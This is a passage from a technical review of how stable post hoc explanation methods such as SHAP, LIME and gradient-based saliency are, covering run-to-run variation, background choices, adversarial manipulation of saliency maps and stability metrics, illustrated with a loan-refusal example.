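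In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) instead attached an interval to each score. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the local linear model as a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient without repeated runs. To check these ranges, they computed 95% intervals from 100 altered copies of the input and counted how often the intervals contained the estimate from 10,000 copies. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the intervals contained that estimate 96.9% of the time for BayesLIME and 89.6% for BayesSHAP, so the BayesSHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow.

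The same calculation predicts how many more copies an explanation needs before its intervals are as narrow as the user wants. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the predicted number ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A single default will therefore be larger than necessary for some inputs and far too small for others.

### The SHAP study on four datasets

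Hwang and colleagues ran the most direct test of SHAP. They used four tabular datasets: German Credit, Diabetes (medical measurements), ACS Income (from an American population survey) and Give Me Some Credit (predicting serious delinquency within two years). They trained five types of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (an ensemble of trees built one after another), a plain neural network and an FT-Transformer (a neural network designed for tables). They explained each case with five random seeds, using 100 background rows each time, the number common in SHAP's tutorials.

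They used a dual-seed protocol, in which one seed controls the model's training and the other controls the explainer's background rows. Varying only the explainer's seed gives the rerun test, while varying only the training seed shows how much retraining changes the explanation. Retraining generally had the larger effect on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, and the explainer's seed had the larger effect on the two large ones. A lender with plenty of data may therefore gain more from stabilizing the explainer than the model.

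The second seed doesn't fully separate the effects of SHAP's two random draws, the feature subsets and the background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the budget of 1,024 subsets covers every subset of the ten features, so the disagreement between Kernel SHAP runs must come from the background rows.

These are the results for the FT-Transformer, as shares of all pairs of runs unless stated otherwise:

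| Dataset | Top-3 set differs, random rows | Leading feature differs, random rows | Leading feature differs, improved sampler | Cases whose leading feature changed within five runs, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the highest average score ranked first in about 96 to 97% of runs. That may be good enough for a lender who reports only one reason, but it isn't for a letter with three, because more than a quarter of the pairs of runs on each dataset produced different sets of top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, even the first reason was unreliable.

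*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) describes the improved sampler, called compress then explain. It uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to choose background rows that together resemble the full data more closely than random rows do. Across five datasets, this reduced the error in the scores by 20 to 45% and roughly halved how much that error varied between runs. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second.

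The modest improvement that Hwang and colleagues found is compatible with this. Halving the noise makes the scores more accurate, but two features with nearly equal scores can still swap order between runs. On the two small datasets, the improved sampler didn't reduce changes in which feature ranked first.

### The reference models

To judge whether a distance between two runs is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with the distance between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among the features. If the total is $T$, feature $i$ gets a share $s_i$ of it on average, and $\kappa$ controls how closely each draw follows those averages, then two draws $X$ and $Y$ satisfy

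$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \frac{2T^2}{1+\kappa}\Bigl(1-\sum_i s_i^2\Bigr)$$

They set $T$ to 0.4, gave the top third of the features 60 to 80% of it, tried a range of values for $\kappa$, and used the smallest resulting distance as the threshold, which is about 0.125 for ten features. Essentially no pair of runs exceeded the threshold on any dataset, including the one where the leading feature changed in 42.9% of pairs.

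This is partly because the total is fixed. If the absolute scores in each of two explanations add up to 0.06, the explanations can't be more than 0.12 apart, however much they disagree. A validator who uses this reference should set $T$ separately for each case, using that case's scores.

For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which starts from a central order and makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of features it reverses:

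$$P(\text{ranking}) \propto q^{\,\text{number of reversed pairs}}$$

At $q = 0.4$, for example, one swap of neighbouring features makes a ranking 0.4 times as likely as the central order. They simulated pairs of rankings for $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5 and again took the smallest average distance as the threshold. On German Credit, the threshold was 0.298 for the top-3 Jaccard distance. Changing one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5, so exceeding the threshold means only that at least one of them changed. A validator can count such changes without any simulation.

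Hwang and colleagues chose values of $q$ that roughly matched the variation they observed. The Mallows reference is therefore useful for comparing explainers, but it can't show how much variation is acceptable.

### Confident predictions can still have unstable explanations

The model gave Alice, the German Credit applicant whose two explanations shared none of their top three features, a 0.94 probability of bad credit. To see how common such cases are, Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on Give Me Some Credit they were less stable for the confident ones with several types of model.

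A likely reason is that SHAP's scores have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset became seriously delinquent. If the average prediction is 0.07 and a safe borrower gets 0.03, the scores for ten features must add up to −0.04. The gaps between the scores can then be so small that a little noise changes their order. Hwang and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, lenders can't skip the rerun test for applicants about whom the model is confident.

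### Why K-Means gives repeatable but different answers

For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests summarizing the background data with K-Means, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Repeated runs find nearly the same centres, so the explanations hardly change. But they can differ greatly from explanations computed from the original rows, because the model's output for an average person isn't the average of its outputs for real people.

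Suppose the background is two people, one with no income and £40,000 in savings, the other with an income of £40,000 and no savings. The model, which takes the smaller of income and savings, gives both a score of 0. Against this background, SHAP attributes 0.25 to the refused applicant's income and 0.75 to her savings. If the background is instead the average of the two people, someone with £20,000 of each, that person's score is 1, the same as the applicant's, and SHAP attributes exactly 0 to both the applicant's income and her savings on every run.

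Both answers are calculated correctly, but changing the background changes what SHAP estimates. Random rows and the improved sampler both estimate the explanation that the full training data would give. K-Means estimates the explanation for a different, smaller population, which may include points that don't exist in the data.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues compared each method's explanations with those that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons under K-Means, 6% under random rows and 16% under the improved sampler, even though a validator who looked only at repeated runs would have picked K-Means.

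The lender should therefore choose the background before the sampler. Comparing a refused applicant with all past applicants explains why her score differs from their average, while comparing her with approved applicants explains why it falls below theirs. Either comparison can be reasonable, and repeated runs can't help the lender decide between them. The lender has to choose one, record it and use it for everyone.

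### Ways to reduce the variation, and what they cost

Using more background rows makes the scores more stable, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, redrawing the background 100 times at each size. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. Features in the middle of the overall ranking moved between its quarters more than those at either end.

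For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that raising the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 sets from 49% to 19%. One run over the 9,000 test cases with 100 rows took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per applicant. With 1,600 rows, each applicant would take more than two and a half minutes. Testing 300 applicants five times would take four hours with 100 rows and 64 hours with 1,600.

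Using all 313 training rows almost eliminated the disagreement on Diabetes. Disagreement remained on German Credit, where 9 to 13% of pairs still had different top-3 sets for the two neural networks. German Credit has 16 features, so SHAP was still sampling subsets of features, and adding background rows doesn't change that.

Exact calculation avoids sampling subsets of features. According to the R Documentation manual page *Kernel SHAP*, the R version can calculate exact values for up to eight features. Tree SHAP can do so for many more features by using the structure of decision trees and ensembles of them, so it is usually the first option to try if the lender's model is of this kind. But the values are exact only for a given background, so a new random sample of rows can still change them. A lender can make each letter repeatable by storing one sample and using it for every applicant,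 but the validator should still test how much the letters would have changed with another sample.

When SHAP uses every subset of features, averaging five runs with 100 background rows each gives the same explanation as one run with all 500 rows, because SHAP averages over the rows. The separate runs take the same amount of computation and also show how much the explanation varies from run to run.

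Intervals show how uncertain each score is, but a letter depends on the order of the scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the order directly. For a neural network on German Credit, they couldn't confirm the top-ranked feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs they tried. The sampling error for those inputs was too large to rule out another feature being first. This figure isn't the share of reruns in which the top feature would change.

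Their method can then estimate how many samples would settle the order of two features:

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\left(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\right)$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two scores, $\tilde\sigma_i$ and $\tilde\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and the scores are 0.01 apart, each feature needs about 3,100 samples. If they are 0.001 apart, it needs about 307,000. One of their algorithms saves time by resampling only the features whose order is in doubt.

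Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch would raise the error rate, so Goldwasser and Hooker either use a test designed for repeated testing or discard the earlier samples for the two features. They ran their algorithms 50 times per input on 30 inputs from each of five datasets, and the error rates stayed within the chosen limits whenever the algorithms finished.

When two features are too close to separate at a reasonable cost, the lender can report the variation. Hwang and colleagues propose a summary of five runs, which for Alice looks like this:

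| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

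They call a feature part of the stable core if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs. None of Alice's features meets this threshold. She is unusual, since the median applicant in the dataset has a stable core of three features. The lender could therefore base a normal letter on the summary for most applicants and reserve extra computation for people like Alice.

The four-out-of-five rule is only an illustration, and it is too lenient for deciding what goes into a letter. A feature that reaches the top three in 60% of all possible runs would meet it about a third of the time. If the rule instead required 16 out of 20 runs, which is also 80%, the same feature would meet it only about 5% of the time.

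## Why small input changes can reverse an explanation

An explainer that gives an applicant the same explanation on every run can still give opposite explanations to two nearly identical applicants. Suppose a lender's score is the larger of income and savings, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, in units of £20,000 with approval at 2, as before. One applicant earns £20,200 and has £20,000 saved, so her inputs are (1.01, 1.00). Another earns £20,000 and has £20,200 saved, so his are (1.00, 1.01). Both score 1.01, and the lender refuses both.

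| Explainer | Her explanation (income, savings) | His explanation (income, savings) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| SHAP with one blank background row | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| Smallest counterfactual change | Raise income by £19,800 | Raise savings by £19,800 |

None of these results involve random sampling. In the SHAP row, her income adds 1.01 if it is included first and 0.01 if included after her savings, for an average of 0.51.

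The gradient and integrated gradients move all the credit from one feature to the other. SHAP moves only 0.01 of it, but if each person's letter listed only the main reason, hers would still list "income" and his "savings". If the two amounts differed by £2 instead of £200, the gradients would still give all the credit to different features, but each SHAP score would change by only 0.0001.

### Searching for the most different explanation

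Few applicants have almost equal income and savings, so a lender might hope that such reversals are rare. For image classifiers, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that they are easy to find. They treated the problem as a search for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that alters its explanation $I$ the most:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel and the same predicted label}$$

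The search takes 300 small steps. Each step changes every pixel in whichever direction increases the difference $D$, then limits each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. The search returns the most altered explanation among the images that kept their label. Increasing one version of $D$ lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, increasing another moves the centre of the saliency map as far as possible, and increasing a third concentrates the scores in a chosen region.

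They ran the first two versions on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with three explainers: gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. For comparison, they also randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With this random noise alone, on average under 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three explainers.

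The maps look more alike than that figure suggests. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would overlap by only 2%, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The highest-scored pixels changed, but mostly within the same areas. The deliberate searches changed the maps far more. In one example of the third version, the classifier still correctly recognized a trailer truck, but the explanation highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to alter, although they reverse completely for the two loan applicants.

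Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, using a classifier trained on 1,000 images to distinguish roses from sunflowers. They made a single targeted change to an input image, designed to reduce the influence of the top three training images. On average, two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. Across the whole training set, influence scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. The classifier became more confident that one altered sunflower was a sunflower, yet the most influential training images were now pink and red roses. Random noise of a similar size changed the scores much less, with an average rank correlation of 0.8 with the original scores.

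In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation in advance. They picked pairs of photographs and altered the first until its saliency map matched the second's. In one example, a picture of a dog got the explanation of a cat. In another, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The manipulation worked for all six explainers they tried, with 100 images each. The predicted label never changed, and the full set of output probabilities typically moved by about 0.001.

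A stable prediction is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is stable. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a bull mastiff. A barely visible change to the photograph moved the classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency maps before and after the change were remarkably different. The paper also reports that LIME's explanations of handwritten digits could change dramatically when noise barely affected the predicted probability, although LIME's own sampling may account for part of that.

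### How the gradient changes

For a smooth model, a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same for every input.

Ghorbani and colleagues worked through a simple nonlinear case, a weighted sum passed through a curve, $f(x) = g(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w\cdot x)\,ww^\top$, so the score of every feature changes by the same proportion:

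$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = \frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

The more inputs a model has, the larger $w\cdot\delta$ can be when each input changes only slightly. Suppose the weight vector $w$ has length 1 and all $d$ weights are the same size, $1/\sqrt d$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign gives $w\cdot\delta = \epsilon\sqrt d$. This is about 4.5$\epsilon$ for a credit model with 20 features and 388$\epsilon$ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are. This helps to explain why deliberate changes have much larger effects than random ones, and why Ghorbani and colleagues found small images harder to attack than large ones.

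The formula can't explain a reversal, however. Since every score changes by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, and so does each feature's share of the total. A reversal needs a model with at least two parts that depend on the features in different ways. The lender's model is about as simple as such a model can be:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\; x_1-x_2)$$

The last term is a ReLU, a common type of unit in neural networks, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. For the first applicant, the unit is on, so its slope of (1, −1) is added to the first term's slope of (0, 1), giving (1, 0). For the second applicant, the unit is off, so the total slope is (0, 1). An image classifier has many such units, and a small change to the image can switch some of them on or off.

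Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The applicants who score 1.01 lie on two straight lines that meet at a right angle. On one line, income is 1.01 and savings are lower, and on the other, savings are 1.01 and income is lower. An applicant who moves around the corner from one line to the other keeps the same score, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) similarly describes attacks on explanations as moving an image along the contour of a decision boundary instead of across it.

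The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues limits how far the gradient can turn. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same output,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \le \beta C\,d(p,q)$$

Here $d(p,q)$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A ReLU creates corners with infinite curvature, so the theorem replaces each one with a softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which rounds the corner. A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder corner. Making this replacement in the lender's model gives the following gradients for income (the gradient for savings is one minus the gradient for income):

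| $\beta$ | Her gradient for income | His gradient for income | Change predicted by the Hessian | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.393 | −0.462 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −1.000 |

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, predicts changes in the gradient well when the model's output bends gradually. Near a sharp corner it predicts almost no change, because the gradient is nearly constant on either side and changes almost entirely at the corner. In a true ReLU network, the Hessian is zero almost everywhere. A validator who checked only the second derivatives at the applicant's input could therefore conclude that the explanation was perfectly stable when a £200 change would reverse it.

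Rounding the corner makes the change in scores much smaller, but income still ranks first for her and savings for him in every row.

Dombrowski and colleagues also tested the curvature account. They left the classifier unchanged and used softplus units only to calculate the explanations. As they reduced $\beta$, the explanations of manipulated images became more like those of the original images. Their theorem covers only gradients, but reducing $\beta$ also worked for the other explanation methods they tried, so curvature is probably a major cause of instability in those methods too. Curvature can't account for unstable explanations of decision trees, whose output is flat between splits and jumps at each one.

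### Changing the units without changing the model

The attacks on images compare explanations of two different inputs, so the model might really treat them differently. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), removes that possibility by changing only how the inputs are recorded. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1. They then made a second network for the same images with every pixel value lowered by 1, and adjusted the constant terms in its first layer to compensate:

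$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m \quad\text{so that}\quad w\cdot(x+m) + b_2 = w\cdot x + b_1$$

where $m$ is the shift. The two networks give the same output and the same gradient for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance. They also tried a shift in the pattern of a checkerboard.

| Explainer | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkerboard shift |
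|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Same |
| Gradient multiplied by input | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | Same | Different |

The black image sets every pixel to the lowest value in the data. When every pixel in the digits shifts by the same amount, the black image shifts with them, but it can't match a checkerboard-patterned shift because it is uniform. By choosing the shift carefully, Kindermans and colleagues made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. They point out that a person would notice the cat but might miss a similar distortion in the explanation of an audio or language model.

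The same thing can easily happen to a lender by accident. Suppose an engineer starts recording income and savings as differences from the average applicant, who earns £30,000 and has £10,000 saved, and adjusts the model so that every score stays the same. A baseline of zero used to mean a person with nothing, who scores 0. It now means the average applicant, who scores 1.5. Integrated gradients attributed 1.01 to the first applicant's income before the change and attributes −0.49 to it after, with 0 attributed to her savings both times. The explanation now shows her income lowering her score instead of raising it, although her score hasn't changed.

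Changing the units of the inputs without changing the model's predictions should not change the explanations. SHAP passes this test if the background rows go through the same conversion as the applicant's data. It can fail if someone supplies a row of zeros as the background, because the choice of units then decides whom the applicant is compared with. The test is worth running whenever preprocessing changes, since any difference in the explanations must come from the explainer or its settings.

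### Is the model or the explainer at fault?

When the inputs do differ, researchers disagree about what a reversal means. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changed explanations in their attacks to the network rather than the explainer, because a gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity at a point both before and after the change. *ExSum* (2022) argues more generally that stability conflicts with correctness, as it did for the model with even and odd reference numbers. Its example is a decision tree that sends inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that many stability tests measure the network's weaknesses instead of the explainer's.

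The gradients of the two loan applicants fit this defence. An extra pound of income would raise her score and an extra pound of savings wouldn't, while the opposite is true for him. But it's hard to call the model erratic, because its score never changes by more than the larger of the changes in income and savings, and never falls when either rises. A sensible lender could choose this rule. The only abrupt change is in which amount determines the score.

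The defence is also weaker for integrated gradients, which are meant to explain the whole score, not just the effect of an extra pound. They attribute none of the score to her savings, although her savings alone would have given her 1.00 out of 1.01.

Even the gradient is accurate only for small changes. It implies that more savings won't help her, but that holds only for the first £200. Another £2,000 would raise her score by 0.09. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* has a theorem about this kind of error. If an explanation changes much more than the model does between nearby inputs, its worst-case infidelity there can't fall below the difference between the explanation's sensitivity and the model's. A gradient can therefore be exactly right for one applicant and still describe the model poorly for slightly different applicants.

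In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tested whether the model or the explanation method causes explanations to be unstable. They used LIME and two Shapley explainers on three kinds of text classifier and four datasets. When they added noise to the inputs, the word rankings changed, and more noise changed them more. When they added noise to the model's output probabilities, the rankings and the top five words stayed the same. They concluded that the model was probably the main source of the instability.

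The unchanged rankings are weaker evidence of LIME's stability than they seem. If every altered copy of a text gets the same noise, the noise only rescales the outputs and adds a constant, which can't change the order of the coefficients in a linear fit. If each copy got its own noise, the highest level would have had a standard deviation of 1 on probabilities that run from 0 to 1, and the rankings would very likely have changed. That they didn't change suggests that every copy got the same noise, in which case the experiment couldn't have revealed a fault in LIME.

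Tang and colleagues also examined the equations that LIME solves. The condition number of these equations indicates how much they can amplify errors in the model's outputs when computing the scores. It stayed below 7 in 500 simulations with 20-word texts, and the researchers treat anything under 30 as stable. This is better evidence that LIME doesn't greatly amplify small errors, but even modest amplification can change the ranking of words with nearly equal scores.

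Leonelli (2026) takes the opposite view in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, arguing that instability is "not a correctable limitation of specific methods" but a structural result of replacing a complex function with a simpler one. A theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives some support to this view. It shows that a simplified version of a model can be almost as accurate as the original on ordinary data and still fail when the population shifts towards cases where the two differ. For example, "the score equals income" describes the lender's model almost perfectly if nearly every applicant has more income than savings, but it fails if many retired people with large savings start to apply, even though the model hasn't changed.

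Leonelli's argument fits the gradients in the worked case, because a gradient approximates the model by a flat plane, and no single plane can match the model on both sides of the corner. But SHAP's two scores also simplify the model, and they moved exactly as far as the inputs did, so simplifying a model doesn't always make the scores unstable. The model's complexity also matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier with two features, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs.

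SHAP's ranking still reverses because the second applicant is identical to the first except that the two amounts are swapped. Any explainer that treats the two features alike must either rank them in opposite orders for these applicants or report a tie. The problem arises when someone turns scores of 0.51 and 0.50 into a first and a second reason, not from an error in the model or in SHAP's calculation.

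Several theoretical results link the stability of explanations to the model's own smoothness, including *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022). Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a robust model gives robust explanations without extra steps. For gradient explanations to be stable, the model's slopes must change slowly as well as its output, as the lender's model shows. Tan and Tian also prove that smoothing the explanation of a model that isn't robust can make the explanation less faithful. The softplus version of the lender's model has this drawback too. With $\beta$ at 1, it gives her savings a gradient of 0.4975, even though an extra pound of savings wouldn't raise her actual score.

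*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that seeking robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. That may be true when several methods agree, but the two applicants' opposite gradients are faithful but unstable.

Whether a reversal counts as a failure depends on what the explanation is for. If a classifier relies partly on background noise that varies between images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation for debugging should probably include the noise. An explanation meant to help people understand the subject of the images should, in their view, leave the noise out and be even more stable than the model. Bove and colleagues add that it also depends on how similar users expect the explanations to be, and that some users may take unexplained differences as proof that the system is unfair.

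An engineer who wants to know which amount determines each applicant's score needs the two opposite gradients. The applicants need to know why the lender refused them, and the lender could give both the same explanation, that neither their income nor their savings reached £40,000. This explanation is stable because it describes the lender's rule instead of dividing the score between two features. A neural network with thousands of units rarely has a rule that short, so for most models a lender has to use attribution scores and measure how much they change.

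## Measuring and improving stability to input changes

To test how much an explanation changes with the input, a validator makes slightly altered copies of real cases and keeps the copies that should have the same explanation as the original.

1. List the changes that could happen to an input in practice and should leave the explanation alone, with their usual size.
2. Make altered copies of each test case, moving related features together.
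3. Run the model on every copy. Keep the copies with the same label and nearly the same output, and record how many fail this check.
4. Explain the original and each remaining copy, using the same random seed and background rows.
5. Record the average and the largest change in the explanation for each case, then give the case one verdict.

For a loan applicant, suitable changes include a small pay rise, a bank balance from the following day, or rounded amounts on the form. Even rounding can change the explanation. The applicant in the previous example had an income of £20,200 and savings of £20,000. Rounded to the nearest £1,000, both are £20,000, so SHAP gives them equal scores and the lender has no basis for calling either the main reason.

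Testing randomly altered copies of an input gives a good estimate of the average change in the explanation but often doesn't find the worst one. If one in twenty such copies changes an applicant's main reason, a sample of fifty still has an 8% chance of including none of them. Deliberately searching for the worst change is more reliable but requires computing many more explanations.

### Measures of input stability

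Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the two within a distance $\epsilon$ of the case:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

Maximum sensitivity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, leaves out the division:

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

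Average sensitivity uses the mean over random copies instead of the maximum. The table below shows these measures for the two applicants from the previous section, with his application (£20,000 of income, £20,200 of savings) treated as an altered copy of hers.

| | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the explanation | 1.41 | 1.43 | 0.014 |
| Change divided by input distance | 100 | 101 | 1 |
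| Does the main reason change? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the amounts differed by £2 instead of £200, the gradient's ratio would be 10,000. The ratio keeps growing as the amounts get closer, so the estimate depends on how small a change the search tries. The estimate also depends on the units, since recording the amounts in pounds instead of units of £20,000 would divide SHAP's ratio by 20,000. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore set no ideal value and use the estimate only to compare explainers.

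They concluded that explainers that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, are more prone to instability than those based on gradients. Their search tried only 40 inputs per case for LIME and SHAP, against 200 for the others, so it was less likely to find the worst cases for those two. But the random sampling in LIME and SHAP inflates the ratio of explanation change to input change. If two runs of LIME on one input differ by 0.02, then two inputs 0.001 apart will have a ratio of about 20 even if the model treats them identically.

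Adding noise makes no sense for categories such as type of employment. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case only with nearby real test cases. This rules out impossible inputs, but an unusual applicant may have no close neighbours and so get no result.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should change when the model's behaviour changes, even if the label doesn't. In their example, a small network gives nearby inputs the same label, although its hidden layer represents some of them much like inputs of the other class. They propose three measures. Relative input stability uses percentage changes, calculated feature by feature:

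$$RIS(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Relative representation stability divides instead by the percentage change in the network's hidden layer, and relative output stability divides by the change in its logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. For all three measures, higher values mean less stability. Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explainers on three tabular datasets, using 100 cases per dataset and 50 copies of each case. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the representation and output measures.

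Percentage changes are unreliable when scores are small. A feature whose score rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has changed by 900% and can dominate the result, even though it hardly affects the prediction. The formula is undefined when a score is exactly zero, as with the gradient for the first applicant's savings.

Relative output stability also works poorly for copies that the validator chose because their outputs nearly match the original's. The denominator is then close to zero, so the result depends mostly on $\epsilon_{\min}$, a constant included only to prevent division by zero. The two applicants have the same score, so SHAP's relative output stability is 28 if the constant is 0.001 and 2,800 if it is 0.00001. For a refusal letter, the top-3 overlap between the original and each copy is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on such constants.

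### Choosing realistic changes

Gaussian noise is easy to generate, but many of the noisy copies may fail the check on the model's output. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the classifier mislabelled about half the copies, and at 0.06 it mislabelled 85%. With normally distributed noise at a standard deviation of 0.04, it labelled only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. A stability result based on those 25 would come from an unusual set of images.

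Other simple changes can produce impossible cases. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* mentions Pawlicki's test of SHAP, which randomly shuffled values, inserted medians and added Gaussian noise. Shuffling incomes between loan applicants could give a student a surgeon's salary.

To avoid this, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, move each case slightly towards a real one. They group the validation data into clusters of about ten and represent each cluster by its most central member. They then shift the case towards the representative of a nearby cluster, by default about 5% of the way. Categorical features can change only to the representative's value. On Adult, a census dataset, explanations were more stable under these changes than under random noise. A validator who relies on random noise may therefore reject an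 explainer for being unstable on unrealistic cases.

A stability test must change related features together. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) adds noise separately to the minimum, average and maximum in a record of network traffic, so a perturbed copy could have a minimum above its average. Vascotto and colleagues remove highly correlated features before training, which makes the test cleaner, but a lender whose model already uses such features can't do this.

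In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) test how redundant features affect explanations. They add a near-duplicate of one feature, explain a case using both, and drop the duplicate's score. They then compare the remaining scores with an explanation of the same case after merging the two features.

Suppose the lender records income twice and the model uses the average of the two records. SHAP now gives the first applicant's two income records 0.26 each and her savings 0.50. Her main reason changes from income to savings, although neither her finances nor her score has changed. Adding the two SHAP values for income before ranking gives 0.52, which makes income the main reason again.

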